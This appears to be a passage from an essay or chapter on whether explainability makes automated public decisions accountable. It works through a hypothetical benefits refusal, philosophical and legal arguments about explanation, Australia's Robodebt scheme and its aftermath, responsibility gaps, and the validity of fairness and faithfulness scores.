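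In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) agree that people should understand automated decisions and accept that models simple enough to read can provide that understanding. They object to post-hoc methods, which they argue promise the reasons for a decision but supply an approximation from a second model.

Their main example is a fictional law school that admits applicants based on undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, an American admission test. They invented data for 150 students and fitted two models. A simple formula misclassified nine students, and a small neural network misclassified six. Applicants can work out how many more points they need from the formula, but not from the network. The school therefore draws a straight line that roughly follows the network's curved boundary between acceptance and rejection. The line is accurate near the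 average applicant and misleading further away. An applicant with an LSAT score of 175 who relied on the line would think she needed a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4.

Popular explanation methods avoid that error by making a new approximation for each applicant, but then two rejected applicants might each have been admitted under the line that explains the other's rejection. If they compared letters, they would discover that the school had not told both of them the rule it applied. Babic and Cohen direct this criticism at two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP. SHAP produces attributions much like the table in Dana's file.

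They compare such methods to a court clerk explaining a judge's decision. A prisoner asks the clerk why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma, and gives that as the reason. This explanation fits the data, but the judge may never have considered diplomas. If the successful prisoners had all worn blue T-shirts, that would have fitted the data too.

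Babic and Cohen discuss an objection from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that people care less about what caused a decision than about whether it follows their community's rules. On her view, a bank that does not know what caused its model's decision could still cite any legitimate reason consistent with the data, such as a low income. Babic and Cohen reply that people who ask for a reason expect the real one.

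Dana's case supports Hadfield more than this reply suggests, because the office could not justify the refusal under the benefit rules, whatever drove the risk score. The real reason matters more in other cases. Suppose the system recommended refusing a man mainly because he had moved house, and he also had savings above the limit. The office could justify the refusal by citing his savings, but an auditor who saw only that justification would not learn that the system penalises people for moving.

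The criticism also has less force when an explanation comes from running the system itself. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) that testers can check an explanation against the system's own outputs, as the deletion and fidelity tests above do. The company could enter Dana's claim again with deposits of €1,250 and confirm that the system recommends approval. The counterfactual in her file would then be true of the system, not just of an approximation. Babic and Cohen accept that letting people run a model this way has some limited benefits, but they advise choosing openly between a readable model and an opaque one that may be more accurate.

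### Making someone pay without an explanation

Strict liability can impose consequences without an explanation, because it makes a defendant liable for causing an injury even if the defendant was not careless. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of American product liability, under which someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without asking how the manufacturer chose the design. The law places the burden of testing on manufacturers because they have resources and expertise that consumers lack.

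Suppose a law made the company behind the benefits system pay €2,000 for every wrongful refusal. In the fairness example above, 70 of the system's 100 errors were refusals of people entitled to support, so the company would owe €140,000 for one week's errors. It would have a strong incentive to find out why the system rejects these people, and no judge would have to understand the model.

But the incentive depends on people appealing. If only seven of the 70 did, the company would pay €14,000 and might find that cheaper than fixing the system. A claimant who receives a refusal with no explanation has little reason to suspect a mistake. If Dana's letter said that her deposits exceeded her declared income, she would know immediately what had gone wrong. Strict liability can make explanations unnecessary in court, but people may still need them to realise that they have a case.

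Strict liability alone would not satisfy Bovens's definition of accountability either, because the company would face consequences without having to explain or justify its conduct to a forum. Some claimants might still prefer it if they were paid quickly.

### When a decision calls for an explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, treat explanation as one tool of accountability and ask when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would also see fewer patients. They observe that this is why new doctors, but not experienced ones, have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues.

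They find that people generally expect an explanation when a decision affected someone other than the decision-maker, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. Dana's refusal meets all three conditions because it affected her, a tribunal can reverse it, and it conflicts with the benefit rules. But practice is inconsistent. In the United States, a judge must explain a criminal sentence, while nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness.

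Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with two other ways to hold AI systems accountable. The last column applies their comparison to the benefits office.

| Tool | Where it works well | Example | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical guarantee | People can define both the problem and the solution completely | A proof that an encryption method is secure | A proof that the software never pays a claim twice |
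| Empirical evidence | People can define good outcomes completely and can wait for some failures | The safety record of an automatic landing system | Error rates for older and younger claimants |
| Explanation | People cannot specify the problem completely, or the inputs may be wrong | A judge's reasons for a sentence | The facts and rules behind Dana's refusal |

Test results would not settle Dana's complaint. Getting 900 claims in 1,000 right is good evidence about the system, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that such evidence cannot establish who was at fault in a particular case. Explanations of single decisions can also miss discrimination that appears only in the statistics. The office would need both statistics and explanations, and it could seldom expect a theoretical guarantee, because most real problems are too messy for one.

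London and Doshi-Velez and colleagues both want to hold AI to the standard that people already apply to humans, but they reach different conclusions because they consider different groups of people. London considers doctors, who often cannot say why a treatment works. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider people who are legally required to give reasons. They recommend that an AI system be able to provide an explanation wherever a human would have to, because decision-makers could otherwise avoid that duty by using AI.

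London's argument is much weaker for benefits than for medicine. He limits it to fields where people do not understand the underlying causes, but people wrote the benefit rules, and Dana's entitlement depends on them. A doctor can often learn whether a diagnosis was right from what happens to the patient, even if nobody knows how the system made it. To learn whether a refusal was right, a benefits office has to apply the rules to the facts, which means going through the reasons.

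### What the people affected are owed

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people have a moral right to explanations, whatever the law provides. On her account, a right exists if it is necessary to protect a weighty and widespread interest from a standing threat, and if the protection is not too burdensome. The interest here is informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. Opacity threatens that ability. Vredenburgh thinks self-advocacy is especially important in hierarchical institutions that people do not join voluntarily. Dana can change supermarkets if one treats her badly, but she cannot apply to a different housing-support scheme.

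An explanation could help Dana correct the mistake by appealing this refusal, and plan for her next claim by putting the loan agreement in writing. Vredenburgh argues that people need causal and normative explanations, both based on rules. Here, a causal explanation would be that the office counted all of Dana's deposits as income, which put her over the limit. A normative one would give the reason for counting unexplained deposits as income. The attribution table in her file provides neither, because it lists contributions to a score without connecting them to any rule.

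*No right to an explanation*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, rejects Vredenburgh's conclusion. It argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. It also argues that such a right does not follow from public reason, the idea that public power must rest on reasons citizens can share.

Other critics want explanations but doubt that the usual kinds empower people. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk imagines a child-protection algorithm that tells parents what they must do to get their child back, such as giving up alcohol, having mental health treatment or moving house. The parents could hardly refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them, so the explanation would increase the state's power over their lives. This is a strong objection to counterfactuals given without reasons, but it matters less for Vredenburgh's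 proposal, which also requires normative explanations. Pamuk would prefer officials to justify the whole system, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards that citizens settle politically.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, also considers whole systems. He argues that people increasingly use opaque computational systems to govern others, and that governing power is legitimate only if it meets a publicity requirement. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether they are governed legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful can meet this requirement only if they explain how they make decisions. As Buijsman reads Lazar, even a system with the best possible outcomes would not be exempt.

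It is less clear that this gives Dana a right to an explanation of her own refusal. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) interprets Lazar as requiring explanations for the community as a whole, including evidence that the training data are appropriate and that the system makes the right decisions for the right reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which also treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy, says that people need not be able to dissect every output. The benefits office could publish how its system generally decides, what data the company used and how often it errs, without explaining any individual letter. That might satisfy much of Lazar's demand while denying Dana what Vredenburgh thinks she is owed.

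### Why an accurate system may not produce good decisions

People who care only about outcomes could ignore both Vredenburgh's and Lazar's arguments. Buijsman therefore starts from outcomes and argues that accuracy alone does not secure good ones. Accuracy describes a system's outputs, but a person usually makes the final decision when the stakes are high. He cites experiments in which some people ignored accurate systems and others followed inaccurate ones.

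Suppose the benefits office chooses between two systems. The first is opaque and makes the correct recommendation on 930 of the 1,000 claims. The official cannot tell when it is wrong, so she accepts every recommendation and the office makes 930 correct decisions. The second is correct on only 900 claims but gives reasons that she can quickly check against the file. She corrects 50 of its 100 errors and mistakenly reverses 10 correct recommendations, so the office makes 940 correct decisions. If she did only as well as in the earlier example of joint performance, the total would be 915 and the office should prefer the opaque system. Even people who think only outcomes matter therefore need to know how much explanations help the official.

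Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have shown little or no benefit in experiments. He blames the methods, because participants who saw these explanations were also no better at predicting what the system would do, which suggests that the explanations hadn't helped them understand it. He also cites a few studies in which explanations designed for a particular task reduced overreliance. His opponents could fairly reply that the office has to choose among existing methods, and that explanations that are good in theory won't correct current errors.

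Explanations may also improve outcomes after the official has signed. Dana agrees that €1,600 reached her account each month but disputes the assumption that all of it was income. Buijsman argues that data and performance figures are not enough for an objection like this, because people have to know the reasoning behind a decision before they can argue against it.

The company must then stop the same mistake from recurring. Sometimes a developer can diagnose an error from its pattern. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, their similar shape and colour made the cause fairly obvious. Subtler errors are harder to trace, and an explanation could help. But Buijsman admits that hopes for precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because developers have few ways to correct a model besides retraining it. Researchers have started to identify and change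 the parts of neural networks that cause particular outputs, though the changes do not always have the intended effects.

He acknowledges that his argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system that leads to better final results despite these difficulties. The remaining objections would have to come from values such as self-advocacy and legitimacy.

### A dilemma for explainable machine learning

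Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that a requirement for explainable machine learning defeats itself. He takes the purpose of the requirement to be meaningful human control, which for this argument means that a person can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an output. The explanation is therefore mainly for the person using the system, such as a loan officer, who knows enough to judge it. The argument has four steps:

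1. An explanation gives the loan officer control only if she can tell whether the considerations in it are acceptable.
2. If she can tell, people already know which considerations are acceptable for that decision.
3. If people know this, programmers can write the considerations into ordinary software, which is easy to explain.
4. Machine learning is therefore unnecessary wherever its explanations would be useful.

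Suppose a system rejects a loan because the applicant is short and lives in a mainly dark-skinned neighbourhood. The loan officer can see that these are terrible reasons. If the system approves another loan because the applicant has little debt compared with her savings and a high income compared with her rent, the officer can see that these reasons are relevant. But then, Robbins argues, the bank could have programmed the debt and income ratios directly and left out height and neighbourhood.

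The argument fails at the third step, because people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how to combine them. Babic and Cohen invented a law school that had already decided to count only grades and test scores. Its neural network still made fewer mistakes than the simple formula, six instead of nine, because it combined grades and test scores differently. The data are made up, but they are enough to show that machine learning can be useful after people have settled which reasons are acceptable.

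The second step is also doubtful, because people can recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones. The official might never have thought to write a rule about moving house, but can still object if the attribution table shows that Dana's recent move added 0.17 to her risk score.

Robbins could reply that an official who does not know how much deposits should count cannot tell whether a contribution of 0.38 was appropriate. He makes a similar point about a loan applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her, but not whether it was high enough to justify a rejection. This reply supports only part of his argument, because an explanation can give the official grounds for rejecting a recommendation even when it does not provide enough information to approve one.

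Robbins also considers explanations that reveal something new. If a diagnostic system relied on a particular eye colour, doctors would not know whether that was an acceptable reason, but they could test it. If eye colour did indicate the disease, programmers could add it to ordinary software. This would not work for patterns that nobody can put into words, and Robbins himself observes that it is hard to describe what a malignant mole looks like.

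His argument is most convincing where written rules already determine the answer. If the benefit rules define income and set a limit, ordinary software can total the income and compare it with the limit. The office might do better to use machine learning to find files that lack important information, such as the source of Dana's deposits.

Robbins also makes a broader claim, independent of the dilemma, that the need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it could do, not from who or what makes it. Banks should explain why they decline loans, so he would not let them use opaque machine learning for that decision. He would let them use it to flag suspicious card payments, because the customer can confirm that she made the payment.

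Robbins would allow it for checking moles too, since a positive result leads only to a biopsy. But the system could also miss a malignant mole, and the patient might then get no biopsy. Robbins notes that one mole-checking system works poorly on dark skin, which he considers a performance problem rather than a lack of explanations. People would find that problem by testing the system.

### Explaining the decision instead of the system

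Buijsman's conclusion is close to Robbins's, but he gives opaque AI a larger role in important decisions. He requires that people be able to explain the final decision, even if they cannot explain the system that helped them make it. Organisations should therefore avoid using AI where its output is the decision, or nearly so, and a person only checks it.

He gives several examples of better roles. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than telling clinicians whether a patient has it. The clinicians then make a diagnosis from results they understand. In a breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system examined each patient's images independently, and the patient went for further tests if either found something suspicious. At a health insurer, an AI system automatically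 pays claims that score highly enough, and employees assess the rest without AI assistance, so a person can explain every rejection.

The benefits office could copy the insurer. In the fairness example, the system recommended approving 660 claims and refusing 340. The office could pay the 660 immediately and give the official the other 340 without any score, recommendation or attribution table. She would then have about seven minutes per claim in her 40 hours, almost three times as long as before. She would have to find her own grounds for refusing Dana, and she might have time to phone and ask about the deposits. The office would also pay 30 people who were not entitled to support. It could estimate the number of these errors by checking a sample of approvals, but it would not catch them all.

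The official would still know that the system had approved none of the claims on her desk, which might make her suspicious of all of them. The insurer presents such claims to employees as complicated cases that need human attention, which may reduce that suspicion. Buijsman reports that the insurer eventually pays a sizable portion of them.

A more serious difficulty is that sorting the claims is itself a decision. In the example, the system would send 42 per cent of claimants under 40 to the official and 26 per cent of older claimants, so younger people would have to wait more often. If one of them asked why the office had paid her neighbour first, nobody could tell her. The sepsis system could create a similar problem, because clinicians can explain a diagnosis by the tests they ran but may not know why the system never suggested another test.

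Buijsman accepts reliability as a justification for automatic approvals, and the office could try to justify the sorting the same way, with figures on errors and waiting times. That may be enough if the delay is short. But for a claimant about to be evicted, a wait of several weeks could do as much harm as a refusal, and the office would then owe her an explanation for the delay too.

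## The case that accountability is a relation between people and institutions

A claimant facing eviction could learn exactly why the benefits office put her file in a slow queue and still lose her home. She needs someone with the power to make the office decide sooner. The institutional view of accountability starts from this difference between having an explanation and having someone who can act on it. An explanation gives people information, but Bovens's definition of accountability also requires a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences, which no property of a model can provide.

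The objection holds even if the explanation is perfect. Suppose the office told Dana in its letter that it had counted her brother's loan as income and that this alone put her over the limit. If no tribunal could hear her appeal, or if the office could ignore the tribunal's ruling, she would fully understand why she was refused but could not make the office change its decision.

### Information without power

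Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, argue that transparency can be disconnected from power. Exposing a wrong changes little if the people responsible have nothing to fear from it. They also doubt that looking inside a system is the right way to understand it, because people, organisations and software produce a decision together. An inspector who read every line of the benefits system's code would not learn that the official had 2 minutes and 24 seconds per file.

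Edwards and Veale (2017) make a more practical objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?* They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives individuals information and assumes they can use it. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to turn an explanation into a successful challenge. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties on organisations, such as assessing a system's impact before using it. On this view, the benefits office should have to look for claimants with loans instead of waiting for each of them to interpret a letter.

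In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Madalina Busuioc (2021) finds that AI causes difficulties at each stage of accountability: information, justification and consequences. Explanations still matter in her account, because a forum that gets poor information will struggle at the later stages too. But an explainability score covers only part of the information stage.

Who receives the information matters as much as its quality. In *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) draws on earlier work by Metcalf and colleagues to describe how, when only developers use explanations, the developer produces the information, judges it and decides what to do about it. One organisation is then the actor, the forum and the decision-maker. If the company behind the benefits system ran the deletion test, found the result satisfactory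 and released the product, nobody outside it could have forced a different outcome.

A forum need not be a court, however. O'Shaughnessy describes US Federal Reserve guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who are independent of the developers, understand the model and have enough influence to change it. Explanation methods suit this work because a critic can combine several inconclusive tests into a reasonable case against a model. The same methods would be much less useful at a bank that let the developers overrule the critics.

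### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard case for the view that explainability brings accountability, because its method was easy to understand and still unlawful. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, going back to the financial year 2010–11. Its method, which did not need machine learning, relied heavily on "income averaging". According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, income averaging neither gave accurate results nor complied with the Social Security Act.

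Averaging divides a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, equally among the year's 26 fortnights. According to ANU Reporter, a magazine of the Australian National University, the scheme then based debts on the difference between this average and the income people had reported while on benefits.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in a year by working 13 of the 26 fortnights, at A$2,000 each. She claims benefits only in the other 13 and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in them. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight. To see what that does, assume a simplified benefit of A$550 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150:

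| | Using her actual income | Using her averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | A$550 | A$125 |
| Benefit she received | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$425 |
| Apparent debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

She owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of A$5,525. Averaging would have been harmless if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, wrote in The Conversation that the method effectively assumed stable earnings all year. That assumption is a poor fit for people who don't work standard full-time hours, and worst for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

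The sentence "We divided your annual income by 26" would explain the income figure behind this debt. It is faithful, because it reports exactly what the calculation did. It would also be stable, and anyone with a calculator could predict the result. Income averaging would do better than almost any AI system on the tests of explanations that a company might offer the benefits office.

Robodebt would have done badly on other tests. The department could have found the errors before sending any letters by comparing averaged incomes with a sample of payslips. Robodebt is therefore evidence against using explainability as a proxy for accountability, but not against measurement in general. It also doesn't show whether the department would have acted on a bad result.

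The method was explainable, but the department didn't explain it to the people it affected. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not identify why or how a debt had arisen, some of them without a telephone number. The department told recipients to check the tax office's figures and upload payslips and bank statements. An explainability score would have missed this failure, because it measures how well a system can be explained, regardless of what the people affected are told.

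When the Commission's report came out, the trade publication Mortgage Business wrote that the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Some people went without food, and some died by suicide. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that in 2017 Centrelink, the government's benefits service, took A$11,500 from one Melbourne woman's bank account without warning.

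### Why it took so long to stop

Ignorance of the method does not explain why the scheme lasted. It was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years. Whiteford, who recalled thinking that "they can't possibly have done that", warned about averaging in 2017.

Recipients also had a forum, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where they could appeal their debts. Community Legal Centres Australia writes that many decisions at the tribunal's first tier ruled against the use of averaging. But the tribunal's power to reverse one person's debt did not give it power over the scheme, and the department went on averaging other people's incomes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-instance decisions with important legal conclusions and creating a system for bringing them to senior officials'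 attention, which indicates that the process broke down after the tribunal had ruled.

Officials also misled other bodies. In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on six people referred to it by the Royal Commission. It found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 inquiry, and that another had misled Department of Social Services officers who were preparing a submission to Cabinet in 2015 (NACC, 2026). The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* reports the Royal Commission's finding that senior public servants misled Cabinet by disclosing neither the reliance on averaging nor the legal advice against it.

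The scheme ended when the dispute reached a court that could decide whether the method was lawful. The Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, and that November the government announced it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for more than A$14,000, launched a class action. In 2020 the government settled the case and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The Blavatnik School puts the amount written off at A$1.75 billion.

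These events gave people their money back but didn't establish how the scheme had come about. The Royal Commission, which the government set up in August 2022, did that using its power to compel people to answer. It issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents. The Commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

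The consequences since then have been mostly financial. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that this adds to an earlier A$112 million agreement, which did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. The article puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, claimants should be paid before the end of 2026, at least seven years after the government raised the debts.

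Individual officials have faced lighter consequences. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reported that by June 2024 the Public Service Commissioner had found that seven current and former public servants breached their obligations, with possible sanctions ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate anyone, partly because it could not impose sanctions or compensate victims. It later investigated six people, found two corrupt and did not refer them for criminal charges. It cleared the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had initiated the robodebt scheme as social services minister. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that he had received misleading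 advice.

This is an example of the problem of many hands. The government as a whole has paid heavily, while most of those who designed, approved and defended the scheme have answered questions about it but have not gone to prison. Whether that is enough depends partly on what accountability is for. The compensation helps people who lost money, but the Melbourne woman whose account Centrelink emptied called the decision not to pursue charges "grossly disappointing".

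Robodebt is also evidence against a simple version of the institutional view, that accountability only requires a forum to exist. Australia already had a tribunal, an ombudsman and a parliament when the scheme began. Accountability came from several bodies, years apart, each with only some of the necessary powers. The Royal Commission could compel evidence but could only recommend reforms and refer people to other bodies. The Federal Court could approve compensation, but it did not settle which officials had misled whom.

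### Whether explanations move blame

The institutional view so far treats explanations as insufficient for accountability. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations can even reduce accountability by drawing blame away from the people who designed a system.

The blame might go to the system. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that people blame someone in response to the reasons behind that person's conduct. A post-hoc explanation presents an output as if it came from reasons, so the system may seem like something that can deserve blame. An explanation may also make the system seem more capable, and people tend to blame those they think could have prevented a harm. If Dana's letter read "The system considered your deposits and decided that you are not eligible", she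 might direct her anger at the system and never ask who bought it.

Blame might also fall on the person the decision is about. Lima and colleagues argue that the control over automated decisions that supporters of counterfactual explanations often promise is largely an illusion, because knowing the reason for a decision doesn't always give someone a way to change it. Telling a loan applicant that she lacks collateral does not help her get any. But once she has the explanation, others may think that she could have acted on it and is partly to blame for the next rejection. According to the counterfactual in Dana's file, the system would have approved her with deposits of €1,250, which could make the refusal look like the result of her own choices.

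Designers choose what an explanation contains, so they could exploit both effects by emphasising the system's role or the claimant's and leaving out their own. Lima and colleagues connect this to "agency laundering", an existing term for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally suspect decision. They also worry that companies could voluntarily adopt explainable systems to make regulation seem unnecessary.

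Most of this is argument, though experiments that Lima and colleagues cite support some of its premises. In one, people blamed AI systems about as much as human judges for bail decisions. Other studies found that people attribute intentions to robots and rely too much on algorithmic recommendations. But Lima and colleagues note that people blame AI systems whether or not the systems are explainable, so these results do not show that adding an explanation increases blame.

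Three of the same researchers, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, later tested that step in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). Across three studies with 1,153 participants, whether an AI system was explainable made no difference to how much participants blamed the system, its developers or its users. This is a serious problem for the claim that explanations draw blame towards machines and away from designers. But the comparison did not cover blame placed on the people subject to the decisions, and the result doesn't rule out that a company could write explanations to deflect blame.

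Robodebt gives another reason to be cautious about the argument. The department shifted a lot of work and suspicion onto recipients, who had to find payslips from years earlier to show that they owed nothing. Evidence to the Royal Commission indicated that Centrelink refused to review some debts without those documents. The department did this with letters that explained almost nothing. Institutions can place the burden on claimants simply by assuming that a calculation is right until someone disproves it. A better explanation might have made that burden lighter for Robodebt recipients.

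Lima and colleagues recommend that developers prefer models simple enough to read, because such models draw more attention to their designers' choices. This may be true among engineers, but income averaging was about as readable as a procedure can be, and it still took a public inquiry to establish who had chosen it and what they knew. Their other recommendations, which depend less on the model, are that organisations record the human decisions at every stage, from commissioning a system to investigating its failures, and test explanations with the people who will receive them. They also favour binding regulation over voluntary commitments.

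### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the person closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

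One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. Many accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice for such an emergency and then returned control to them in the middle of it.

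The official who signed Dana's refusal could easily end up in this position. Her name is on the letter, and the manager who allotted the 40 hours does not appear in the file. An explanation might make things worse for her. In a later inquiry, the office could argue that the attribution table showed her exactly where to look and that she still failed to ask about the money. The table would be evidence that she had the information, but not that she lacked the time to use it.

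Explanations could plausibly displace responsibility in this way even if nobody thinks of the system as an agent, but this isn't inevitable. After Robodebt, the Royal Commission, which had the strongest powers of the investigators, examined ministers and senior officials. The department had hired short-term staff without the necessary expertise to handle the flood of enquiries, and they would have been convenient to blame. The Commission instead recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback and be heard. A forum that can demand emails and contracts has less reason to limit its inquiry to the person named on the letter.

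### Four responsibility gaps

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine causes harm and it seems inappropriate to hold any person responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the worry about machines that learn, because their makers cannot fully predict or control them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the term covers several problems. These problems have technical, organisational and legal causes, and they can occur with systems that do not learn, such as Robodebt.

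| Gap | What is missing | What an explanation could contribute in Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person with enough knowledge and control to deserve blame | Some knowledge for the official, but no more time or authority |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand their own actions and explain them to one another | A way for the official to tell Dana what drove the recommendation |
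| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to obtain an account from public bodies | Evidence for a tribunal, provided that one can demand it |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | A warning to the company's engineers, if they look for one and have a reason to act |

Explanations help most with moral accountability, where the problem is that people no longer understand what they are part of. They help somewhat with public accountability, but a tenants' association that has a faithful explanation still needs someone who is obliged to answer its questions. They help least with culpability and active responsibility. Understanding a recommendation does not give an official the authority to change it, and an engineer whose bonus depends on the release date may read a worrying explanation and release the system anyway.

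Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "solutionism" for attempts to close the gaps with a single technical or legal tool. They propose designing the whole arrangement of people and technology for meaningful human control. The benefits office would then have to consider the model, the official's workload and training, and who in the company must respond when she reports a mistake. This proposal is demanding and much harder to write into a contract than a pass mark on a deletion test.

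### What a forum needs to know

Defenders of explainability can accept nearly all of this and reply that a forum without information cannot judge. A tribunal with unlimited power over the benefits office would be useless if nobody could tell it what the office had done. Lima and colleagues partly accept this reply, agreeing that explainable systems are necessary for using decision-making algorithms responsibly. Knowing that they may have to explain a decision may also lead people to act better before any forum meets. O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer of a lending company who argued that having to give customers reasons forces developers to ask, "[a]re you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?"

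Robodebt supports this reply. Recipients who did not know how their debts had arisen could not easily dispute them. The Ombudsman received misleading answers when it investigated in 2017. The second round of compensation came after the Royal Commission had uncovered facts that the first settlement left out. The Commission evidently thought information mattered too, since it recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language on their websites and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

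But much of the missing information was about people. The Royal Commission needed to know who had seen the legal advice, what Cabinet had heard, and why the scheme continued after the tribunal's decisions. No method for explaining a model would have produced those facts, and the department did not want to volunteer them. The Commission obtained them by using its legal powers to demand nearly a million documents. For the same reason, its recommendations covered power as well as openness. It asked for a clear path to review for those affected, a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions, a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman, and stronger powers for the Ombudsman to obtain information.

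Progress on these recommendations has been uneven. In 2026 the NACC considered the reforms since the Royal Commission sufficient to prevent a repeat of the corrupt conduct it had found. On automated decisions, however, IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* noted in 2024 that the proposed auditing body did not yet exist. In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decision-making in government.

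Robodebt therefore shows that an explainable system is not enough for accountability, but it does not refute the claim that a forum needs explanations. It also cannot show how much a forum would lose if the model were opaque, because the method of dividing annual income by 26 was transparent. That simplicity probably helped the scheme's opponents, since lawyers could compare one rule with the Social Security Act and argue that every debt based on that rule was unlawful. If a neural network had estimated each person's income, a tribunal could still have checked any single debt against payslips, but the lawyers might have had to challenge the debts one at a time.

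## Whether explainability, fairness and trust scores measure what they are named after

Lawyers challenging a neural network would have no rule as simple as Robodebt's to examine, so they would depend more on test scores from the company that built the system or from an auditor. The argument for replacing human oversight with scores depends on them even more. In both cases, scores for faithfulness, fairness and trust are useful only if they measure those things.

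### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long measured constructs, which are things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. They infer a construct from something observable, for example by using income to estimate socioeconomic status. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms people attribute to unfair AI come from a mismatch between a construct and the quantity developers measured. They recommend checking a measure's reliability and validity.

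A reliable measure gives the same result as long as what it measures stays the same. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system used an unreliable measure of monthly income. It added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month period set by the date they applied. Human Rights Watch reported that someone paid a £1,000 monthly wage on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so get too little benefit. If the same person had applied on a different date, the system might have recorded the correct income.

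A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. A reliable measure gives consistent results, but it can still be invalid. For example, the system in the benefits office would count Dana's loan as income every time it ran. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity, and the last column of the table shows how each applies to a faithfulness score.

| Aspect | What should hold | In the benefits office |
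|---|---|---|
| Face | Results look plausible | An explanation that lists facts at random scores badly |
| Content | The measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | The test covers facts that matter only in combination |
| Convergent | Results agree with established measures of the same construct | Other faithfulness tests rank the explanations in the same order |
| Discriminant | Results do not track a different construct | Explanations do not score better merely for being short |
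| Predictive | Results predict related facts that the measure does not use | Engineers find more faults when they use high-scoring explanations |
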